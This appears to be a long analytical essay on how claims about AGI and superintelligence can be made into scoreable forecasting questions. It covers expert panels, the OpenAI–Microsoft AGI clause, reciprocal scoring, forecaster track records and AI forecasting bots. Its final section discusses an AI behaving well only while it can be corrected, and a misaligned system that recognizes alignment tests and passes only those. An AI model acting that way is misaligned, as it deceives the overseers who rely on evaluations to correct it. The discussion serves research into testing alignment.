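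A platform with many similar questions can use a standing council to settle them. In 2019 Parallel, which also published the forecasting dictionary, recruited AI researchers who volunteered to settle questions for any forecasting project. They could rule on whether a given year's technology was good enough to produce a superhuman Othello player, even if nobody had built one. They could also say how plausible they found a research agenda after three years.

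*Long list of AI questions* has a council estimate how much less computing power AI needs to match the best performance of April 2023 on a large collection of machine-learning benchmarks. The question resolves to the council's best estimate of the average number of halvings per benchmark, where a fall to an eighth counts as three halvings. Measuring this properly for every benchmark would be a research project. A council can also publish its verdicts, which lets forecasters learn how it reasons, but somebody has to keep it running until the last question closes, here in 2035.

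### Polls and expert panels

Manifold users can bet on a claim similar to the two-year claim, but with a limit of six months. Users vote in a monthly poll on whether "weak" AGI exists, and a second monthly poll, on whether superintelligence exists, was to start in September 2024. The polls leave both terms undefined, except that the system need not be able to manipulate the physical world. The limit runs from the first month in which more people answer yes than no on AGI. The market resolves no if seven months then pass without a majority for superintelligence, and yes if that majority comes sooner, or even before the one for AGI.

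The market's creator deliberately left the terms undefined because other markets relied on "arbitrary resolution criteria chosen by a single person". At the start, a third of respondents already believed that weak AGI existed, and the trend pointed to a majority in February 2025.

Starting the countdown at the first majority makes the result sensitive to chance. Suppose 45% of users believe that AGI exists, and a fresh random sample of 100 answers each month. The chance of a yes majority is about 13% in any one month, but the chance of at least one within a year is more than 80%. The real polls probably attract many of the same people each time, which reduces this problem, but some of those people may also have bets on the result. Requiring a majority for three months in a row would reduce the effect of chance, but it wouldn't stop people from voting to win their bets.

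Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?* uses a yearly poll about the previous year. Its creator argues that nobody knows which definition of AGI people will converge on, and that the market can describe how people use the term without prescribing a definition. A poll works well for that purpose but not for finding out what AI will be able to do, because the answer could change from no to yes without any change in the technology. President Trump's order showed how quickly official usage can change.

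A question can combine a written definition with an expert vote. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, asks when most of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert gives a date of 2050, with a one-in-four chance of agreement by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. These dates are for the panel's agreement, which may come years after an AGI system goes on sale. Many of the people who vote in 2050 will also not have made forecasts in 2026.

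A larger panel corrects only the errors that its members make independently. If each judge independently has an 80% chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of eleven about 99% of the time. Adding judges doesn't help if the same misleading demonstration has fooled all of them.

### The panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

The most valuable question anyone has assigned to an AGI panel was whether OpenAI had achieved AGI under its contract with Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some of its "pre-AGI technologies", so the two companies needed to know when AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from that point on. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable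 work, which is hard to apply in a commercial dispute. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement used a financial definition instead, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

Profit is easier to measure than intelligence but is a poor proxy for it, since a company could earn $100 billion from chatbots that nobody considers AGI. Until the money has come in, people could also disagree about whether the "able to generate" condition has been met.

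In October 2025 the companies replaced this with an independent expert panel, which would verify any declaration of AGI that OpenAI made (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at the same point or in 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not name the panel's members or give the definition of AGI they would use.

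The panel could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, which OpenAI had a reason to do because verification would end the payments. But the panel had no announced power to act before OpenAI declared anything, so it offered no protection if OpenAI stayed silent. The 2030 limit was sensible because it capped how much could depend on the panel's verdict.

The panel did not last long. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms, under which the payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and have a total cap. With billions of dollars at stake, the companies had chosen a date and a cap, which an accountant can check. Willison read the new terms as the end of the AGI clause. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, agreed, and wrote that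 there is no longer an independent panel. So when Brockman said "we're there" in September, this did not trigger a review that could cost Microsoft its share of the revenue.

### Scoring forecasts without an outcome

Judges can settle a question only when its date comes. For a question about 2100, researchers have looked for ways to score forecasters now, using nothing but other people's answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring:

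1. Choose forecasters who have been highly accurate on ordinary questions.
2. Assign them at random to two teams.
3. Ask each team to predict the median forecast of the other.
4. Score the predictions as soon as both teams have answered.

Suppose a forecaster reports *q* and her penalty is (*q* − *M*)², where *M* is the median the other team will report. She does best by reporting her expected value of *M*. This equals her own estimate of the risk only if she thinks the others are as well informed as she is and will reason as well. Choosing skilled forecasters makes this assumption more plausible, and is the main difference between reciprocal scoring and asking people to guess what their peers think.

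The mathematics also allows bad equilibria, where an equilibrium is a situation in which no one gains by changing course alone. If everyone lazily answered 50% every time, nobody could improve her score by answering anything else. Collusion could produce another bad equilibrium. Karger and colleagues want rules that make these strategies impractical or unattractive, so that the best remaining strategy is to study the question and answer it carefully.

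They propose "shadowing" every long-range question with a reciprocal one. For example, forecasters would give their probability of an engineered pandemic within 25 years and also predict the other team's forecast. They would learn within days how accurate that second prediction was. Teams could be scored the same way on judgments that no outcome will ever settle, such as which questions are most informative or which explanations are most insightful.

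The evidence that reciprocal scoring works comes from questions that do resolve. The 2022 proposal, citing a 2021 study by Karger and others, describes reciprocal and ordinary scores as highly correlated, at least in the short run. But short-run questions are the easy case. Two skilled teams forecasting next quarter's inflation can rely on the same good data, so their medians are close to the truth and to each other. For extinction by 2100, they might agree just as closely because they share habits of thought. Karger and colleagues accept that reciprocal scores are only a "silver standard", and would trust them only where the scores make forecasts less noisy or less biased, or help predict measurable outcomes.

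In the 1930s, John Maynard Keynes described the danger of rewarding people for predicting each other's judgments. He compared investors to entrants in a newspaper contest who win by picking the faces that other entrants will find prettiest. Suppose a forecaster has good reasons to put a risk at 30% but knows that the other team will say 5%. If she reports 30%, her penalty is (0.30 − 0.05)² = 0.0625, but if she repeats the other team's mistake, her penalty is zero. She can safely report 30% if the other team is likely to discover her reasons too, but she will be penalized for using an insight that only she has.

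Under reciprocal scoring, a forecast's score can depend more on the choice of group than on anything else. In McCaslin and colleagues' study, the experts' average forecast for extinction from AI was 17%, while the superforecasters' was 0.25%. A forecast of 17% would therefore score almost perfectly against the experts and badly against the superforecasters. Reciprocal scoring can identify who understands each group's thinking, but not which group is right.

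Reciprocal scoring belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which reward people according to how their reports relate to other people's. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec of MIT published in 2004. Respondents answer a question and predict what share of others will give each answer. They earn more for answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% of respondents say that a system is superintelligent and the typical prediction was 20%, a yes earns log₂(0.30/0.20) ≈ 0.58, while a no earns log₂(0.70/0.80) ≈ −0.19. People who say yes can therefore do better despite being in the minority.

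This rewards honesty because someone's own opinion is evidence about what others think. A person who believes the system is superintelligent should expect more people to agree than the average respondent predicts, so she should expect her true opinion to be the surprisingly common one. The proof requires a large group whose members start from the same assumptions, and people who disagree about AI probably don't.

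A related method asks people to predict how others will answer, then selects the answer that gets more votes than predicted. This can sometimes correct a mistake that most people share. For example, most people wrongly say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also tend to know that others get it wrong, so "no" gets more votes than people predicted. Employees who have used an unreleased AI system might have this kind of knowledge, but nobody has it about the year 2100.

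Self-resolving markets apply the idea to trading. In a design that Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen proposed in 2023, forecasters report one after another, each seeing the earlier forecasts, and the market closes at a random point. The last few forecasters receive a fixed payment. The mechanism scores the others against the final forecast, which stands in for the truth because the last forecaster had the most information.

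With a squared score, a forecaster who moved the forecast from 10% to 30% would earn (0.10 − 0.40)² − (0.30 − 0.40)² = 0.08 if the final forecast was 40%. If later forecasters ignored her evidence and returned the forecast to 10%, she would lose 0.04. The proof that supports this design assumes ideal forecasters who learn from each other's reports. Real forecasters might adopt a view because it is popular, and the market would reward those who adopted it early.

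### How a vote share became a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute had a simpler problem with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, because it reported predicted vote shares as probabilities. In November 2025 it said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. The scenarios were much the same as those economists considered in the Chicago Fed survey. But the institute had not asked panelists how likely each scenario was. It had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

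These are different quantities. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of a world in which 70% of the panel would vote "rapid", and a 90% chance of one in which 20% would. The share she should expect is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 20% = 25%. Reading this as her probability of rapid progress makes it two and a half times too high. Forecasters with other beliefs would give the same answer:

| Chance of a rapid world | Share voting "rapid" if it is | Share voting "rapid" if it isn't | Expected share |
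|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 20% | 25% |
| 25% | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| 0% | – | 25% | 25% |

The error can also go in the opposite direction. With the vote shares in the first row, someone who is 90% sure of rapid progress should answer 65%.

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute used squared error, for which the best answer is the average share, 25% in the first row. If it had used absolute error, the best answer would have been the more likely of the two results, 20%. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question filled three and a half pages, mostly with descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't repeat at the end what panelists should estimate. One superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. A footnote in the report added a third version, the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

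The institute corrected the report within weeks of critics pointing this out. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction fixes the description but not the data, because nobody knows how many panelists answered the question the institute asked and how many gave their own probability of the scenario.

The institute's researchers defended asking about the panel on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question could never be scored, and that a panel's verdict is more trustworthy than one stubborn member's. They also considered the mistake minor in a report with 18 questions. The critics agreed that it didn't undermine the rest of the report, but replied that a single number mixes what someone expects from AI with what she expects from the panel. They suggested asking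 for the probability of each scenario, the probability that it will get the most votes, and the share of votes it would get if it came true. The second can always be scored, and the third can be scored if the scenario occurs. The institute's later question about AGI asks for the probability of a majority, which avoids confusing a share with a probability, but the answer still depends on both the event and the vote.

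Another complaint concerned the slow scenario, the slowest that panelists could choose. In it, by 2030, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a day, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. One critic put the chance of even this much progress well below one in a thousand, and argued that calling it "slow" would make people think of faster progress as normal. The institute replied that "best matching" covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that level. It agreed to add the words "best matching" to its results.

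Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's tasks, so the critic's probability for the software part looks far too low. But the critic's complaint about framing doesn't depend on that forecast. A panelist who expects AI to stall and one who expects it to do a day's programming both have to choose "slow", so their votes can't show how much they disagree.

### A panel for the two-year claim

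The weakest point of the draft question is that a company with a superintelligent system may refuse to deposit a copy. A panel clause could cover this case:

"If no company deposits a winning system in time, eleven experts without financial ties to AI companies review the public evidence and anything that companies show them in confidence. METR appoints them, and a replacement for each, before the 24 months begin. Each expert writes down a probability that some company had a superintelligent system by the deadline. The answer is yes if at least eight give a probability of 90% or more."

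The clause lets the panel use evidence that doesn't fit the contests, such as a sudden series of discoveries from one laboratory or the testimony of people who worked there. But the experts would still have to decide how much counts as "greatly" and whether brilliance in mathematics makes up for poor judgment in business. The writer can leave them less to decide by telling them to estimate whether the system would have passed the contests, instead of applying their own ideas of superintelligence. Their estimates could still differ widely if the company showed them only a few selected results.

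A forecaster also has to allow for the panel's mistakes. Suppose the claim has a 17% chance of being true, companies deposit nothing, and the panel says yes 80% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. The chance of a yes is then 0.17 × 0.80 + 0.83 × 0.05, or about 18%. That is almost the same as the chance that the claim is true, but nearly a quarter of the yes verdicts would be wrong. A forecaster who made the same assumptions, except that the panel would say yes to 20% of false claims, would put the chance of a yes at about 30%. The organizers should therefore ask forecasters how likely the claim is to be true, how likely the panel is to say yes if it is true, and how likely the panel is to say yes if it is false, even though they can score only the forecast of the verdict.

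## Scoring the forecasts: what settled questions have shown

Enough questions about AI have now settled for researchers to check forecasters' records, but the results depend heavily on who picked the questions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks "the loudest public predictions about AI". Five had settled by September 2026, and only the prediction that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A few weeks later, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little from AI. Both findings can be right, because a prediction usually has to be dramatic to get much public attention, whereas Todd mostly looked at surveys that asked for numbers.

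It is fairer to set the questions before anyone knows the answers and then score all of them. The date of the review matters too. When Todd wrote in October 2026, an end-of-year forecast could already have proved too low, but not yet too high. Reviews done before the deadlines therefore find too many underestimates.

Questions also tend to share a cause. If the errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of *ρ*, they reveal about as much about a forecaster's typical error as

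*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent questions would. With a correlation of 0.5, ten benchmark questions are worth fewer than two independent ones. A better language model raises the score on all ten, so someone who failed to foresee the model will be wrong ten times.

### The 2022 tournament

The best record with questions fixed in advance comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. It had 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They first made forecasts alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and finally debated in mixed groups, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. The organizers promised prizes for accuracy on the questions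 about 2024 and 2030.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
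| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. How strongly this favors the experts depends on how independent the four outcomes were. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column gives that group's probability for all four, and the experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters'. If all four had the same cause, the evidence is no stronger than a single row, where the experts' probability is two to four times as high.

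The olympiad result also needs some care because the question asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it could be settled this early only because AI did win. Without that question, the average is still higher for the experts (30%) than for the superforecasters (12%).

The groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. This may be partly because the experts expected more progress from technology in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

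Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and these algorithms are hard to beat on such questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

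Forecasters had underestimated AI before. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. At first, AI experts and superforecasters both gave forecasts that were far too low. By the second year the AI experts were better calibrated, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

### The expert panel, and a survey of enthusiasts

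The institute's newer panel has been forecasting since mid-2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys of the panel's 339 experts. Todd, a panel member, has compared several of its forecasts with what happened.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the main FrontierMath tiers | Median expert: 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
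| Longest 80% time horizon | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of US work that AI assists | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The forecasts were most clearly wrong on FrontierMath. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was 32%, which AI passed by the end of 2025.

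The Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on April 20, 2026, when the record time horizon was 1.5 hours. METR published the 3.1-hour result on May 8, three days before the survey closed. By November, public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If success falls with task length at the rate assumed in the earlier example, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of almost seven hours, twice the panel's median forecast for the end of the year. The tasks have changed, so this is only a rough comparison.

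The forecast about work was also too low, but it started from a wrong figure. Murphy and colleagues note that panelists saw a baseline of 2% for late 2024, which the economists who produced it later revised to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The panelists expected the share to double. If the 5.7% comes from the same series, the real increase was about 40%, so they underestimated the level of use but overestimated its growth.

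Some forecasters did much better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of whom came through a newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, so the group took rapid progress more seriously than most people do. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were almost exactly right about RE-Bench, 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills, and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified.

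They did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined revenue rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error again came from an outdated baseline, since the survey gave $4.7 billion when the figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct baseline would have given only $19.2 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

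Forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. This deserves less credit than it may seem to, because assuming no change would have produced the same forecast. It is still evidence against concluding from the benchmark results that the boldest forecasts are always best. *AI 2027*, for example, predicted faster progress than has occurred on most measures.

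The panel's forecasts have since shifted toward faster progress. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### What forecasters expected of AI in mathematics

Forecasters were furthest off about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. In August and September 2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of these problems by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027. In mid-2026, the 17 respondents to Metaculus' *When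 will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035, though that question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis two months later.

The panelists' written reasons help explain the miss. Those with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and argued that the rest needed new concepts that language models could not invent. The base rate was accurate, but it measured how fast humans solve such problems. Panelists with high forecasts often relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one within a year or a year and a half. Others dismissed this as corporate talk. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a similar prediction that July,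 and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Many of the low forecasts will nevertheless score well. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2027 forecast was so low because he took "solved" to mean recognized by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which has a two-year wait. On that reading, the 2027 question will resolve no, although AI solved the problem 15 months before the deadline. Mayland's Brier score will be 0.0004 and the median expert's 0.01, both nearly perfect. If recognition comes by 2030, Mayland will score 0.36 on the second question and the median expert 0.64. Only the 2030 score will be much evidence of who understood AI, because the 2027 score depends on how carefully forecasters read the rules.

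### From near questions to distant ones

People want these records mainly to decide whom to trust about events decades away. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the settled questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of each of various existential risks. With 169 people, the margin of error on such a correlation is about 0.15 either way, so a weak link could still exist. The accurate forecasters disagreed about the risks in much the same way as the inaccurate ones, so accuracy can't yet be used to pick a side. Nobody can test whether accurate forecasters will prove more accurate about the risks until the risks have had time to materialize.

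Epoch AI similarly found that, among the 421 forecasters, those who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when powerful AI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently. Lifland, for example, expects powerful AI much sooner than Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress toward it.

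Direct evidence about long-range accuracy is scarce because it takes years to find out whether such forecasts were right. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's early studies fell toward chance about five years out. In 2023, Tetlock and three colleagues published an analysis of forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead on the topics where specialists had no advantage in short-range forecasts.

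That last result is some reason to trust people with good short-range records, at least within their subject. But the researchers had deliberately chosen things that change slowly. A country usually needs years to build a nuclear weapon, and forecasters can see its reactors. As many people imagine it, the arrival of superintelligence would be a sudden break in the trends that good forecasters rely on.

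*AIA Forecaster* (2025) also notes that superforecasters' skill may not carry over between subjects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, makes the same point about people with strong records of forecasting AI. In a 2021 forecast of the years to 2026, Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and he was close on the size of the largest training runs. He also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, which mostly didn't happen. Nardo argues that politics and the economy will increasingly determine how AI goes, and that nobody can predict them by extending a trend line.

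I would put most weight on whether the near and distant forecasts depend on the same belief.

The ladder's first rung for the two-year claim was that a company would be improving its models at four times the old pace within eight months. Suppose one forecaster gave this a 60% chance and a skeptic gave it 20%. If it happens, an observer who had trusted them equally should now trust the first forecaster three times as much about the pace of research. Say the first forecaster now gives the two-year claim 25% and the skeptic gives it 5%. Weighting them three to one gives 20%, compared with 15% for a simple average. But if the skeptic really doubted that faster research leads to superintelligence at all, the outcome didn't test that doubt, and the observer has no reason to move away from 15%.

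### Probabilities too small to measure

Disagreements about extinction often involve probabilities far below 1%, where how the question is asked can affect the answer more than the respondent's beliefs do. In research published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percent, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

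The two versions differed in both format and examples, so comparing them can't show which had the larger effect. A percentage scale probably raises people's estimates, because 1% feels like the smallest natural answer and 1 in 15 million means typing 0.0000067%. The examples may lower estimates by suggesting that rare accidents are the right comparison. Professional forecasters have more practice with small numbers and may be less easily swayed. Still, the experts' 17% and the superforecasters' 0.25% in McCaslin and colleagues' study differ by only a factor of 68.

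Scoring does little to correct such errors. If the true chance is 1 in 15 million, a forecast of 0.25% has an expected Brier penalty only about 0.000006 higher than a forecast that is exactly right. It would also take about 1,200 independent questions, all resolving no, to reject the hypothesis that events a forecaster puts at 0.25% happen that often.

### AI forecasters

AI systems can now forecast almost as well as skilled people, at least on short questions. In July 2025, Lu tested leading models on 464 Metaculus questions and found them still significantly worse than a group of experts (*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*). Metaculus runs tournaments between a team of ten human forecasters, known as Pros, and a team of the ten best bots.

 

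Metaculus picks the Pros for their records of accuracy. A score of zero means the bot and Pro teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant.

The Pros may have had a modest lead over the bots in the spring tournament, where the 95% confidence interval on the 99 shared questions ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. In the summer, four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot.

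Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, using the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally forecast and update together. The institute acknowledges that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall.

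Good Judgment's other objection is that a system could come close to the best humans by copying the market. This objection is more relevant to superintelligence, because questions about the 2030s rarely have a market worth copying. On some ForecastBench questions, the models can see the current price on a prediction market, and forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it saw. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than the market price and that none demonstrably beat it. The objection applies less to the Metaculus result, because the organizers hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots.

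Some skeptics have changed their minds about AI forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that AI forecasters were now close to human performance, though they had not been a year earlier. He works with a company that builds them.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked an AI forecasting system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the wording. Their agreement is only somewhat reassuring, since all three could be making the same mistake and nobody can score them before 2040. Even then, scoring may be impossible because the United States doesn't routinely count colds, a problem noted in the first system's output.

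At that price, anyone could buy a thousand forecasts of the two-year claim for $8,000. But they might have to wait until 2034 to learn which were accurate, and the question could be resolved wrongly if a company kept its system secret. The money would be better spent on the ladder's early rungs, where a forecaster, human or not, can build a record within months.

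## Claims that resist being turned into questions

An early rung is useful because some later event will settle the claim it points to. For a few claims about superintelligence, it is hard to say what that event could be. When McCaslin and colleagues had a team turn expert interviews into forecasting questions, the team left at least a dozen of the experts' scenarios without resolution rules. One expert had described an economy that is "getting crazy", and another a hugely destructive weapon of a kind nobody has conceived yet.

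Most claims that resist being turned into questions face both practical obstacles and obstacles of principle. More money, better access or more careful drafting would remove the practical ones, but the others would remain however hard people tried.

### Extinction, and who would collect the bet

"AI will wipe out humanity" is unusually clear for a claim about superintelligence. McCaslin and colleagues asked whether the human population would fall below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. The threshold settles whether a few survivors in a bunker count. But it excludes most disasters that people would call the end of the world. A disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave about eight million people, so the question would resolve no. "Proximate cause" is also vague, since a judge would have to decide whether it covers a pathogen that an AI designed and a person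 released.

Anyone alive at the start of 2100 could resolve the question "Will humanity go extinct before 2100?" as no. But no wording would let people resolve it as yes, because nobody would be left to confirm the extinction or score the forecasts.

Markets can't price the risk either, because a trader who correctly bets on extinction won't be alive to spend her winnings. Hanson has suggested trading tickets to refuges, since a place in a shelter becomes more valuable as the danger grows. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* objects that even if some winners could collect, traders who overestimate the risk would lose money steadily, while those who underestimate it would lose nothing until the disaster. The post proposes markets in near misses instead, such as accidents in biotechnology, because they recur and people survive them.

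An AI version could count how often developers have to shut down a system that is seeking power, but it would leave out how likely such an incident is to end in extinction, which is what people mostly disagree about. The pseudonymous blogger titotal makes a similar point in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A trend line through past deaths from AI would probably predict a tiny risk of extinction, but it would reflect only current technology, while people are worried about future systems.

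The distortion also affects markets on related events, as *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* notes. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a major AI accident, and half of such accidents would kill everyone. Traders can collect only if there are survivors, which has a 90% chance, and there is a 10% chance of an accident that leaves survivors. Traders who care only about money will therefore price the accident at about 11 cents on the dollar (10/90), although its true chance is 20%.

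A loan comes closer to a workable bet, because the person who expects doom gets the money while she can still spend it. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI had not ended the world by 2030. Caplan, writing for Econlib (2017), called this primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without betting. The terms are therefore weak evidence of anyone's forecast, because the chance of doom at which Yudkowsky breaks even depends on the real interest rate. It is 50% at a rate of zero, 35% at 2%, and zero at 5.5%.

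*If humanity survives this century, what alpha will we retroactively assign* is a market that relies on a panel of experts in 2100 to estimate how likely humanity's survival was as of the start of 2024. This avoids the problem that no one could collect on a bet on extinction, but the panel will exist only if humanity survives, and its members may conclude from this that there was never much danger.

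### What an AI would do if nobody could correct it

A company might say that its AI would behave well even if people could no longer correct it. Good behavior today doesn't settle the claim, because a system with other aims would also have a reason to behave well while people can still change it or switch it off.

The most careful attempt is a question from McCaslin and colleagues, which resolves yes if no aligned AGI exists by 2070. To count as one, a system must:

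- score as well on exam questions and programming problems as Metaculus's stronger AGI question originally required;
- do well on the best alignment tests of the day, according to a panel;
- convince leading safety researchers. Their median confidence that it is truly aligned, and not deceiving them, must be at least 75%, and fewer than 10% of them may put it below 50%.

The answer depends mostly on the last condition, which replaces the fact with what researchers believe. If a system fooled nearly all of them, it would count as aligned. A yes also covers two different futures, one in which nobody has built AGI and one in which somebody has but researchers don't trust it. Another question in the study, taken from a forecasting platform, is whether OpenAI will announce by the end of June 2027 that it has solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. The answer to that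 question would settle even less, because it depends on what one company says.

Passing an alignment test is weaker evidence that an AI is aligned if the AI can tell it is being tested. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being aligned, and that an aligned system always passes. If a misaligned system recognizes half of the tests and passes only those, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 67%. If it recognizes 95% of them, a pass raises the chance only to 51%. More work on tools for reading what goes on inside a neural network, and on tests that are harder to recognize, would help with part of the problem.

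Writers disagree about whether the remaining claims are untestable in principle. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on AI that could. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that there is a long range of capability between the two. They compare AI in that range to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. If AI spends years in that range, people will see how systems behave when correcting them is difficult but still possible, but they will learn very little if it passes through in weeks.

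### What would have happened otherwise

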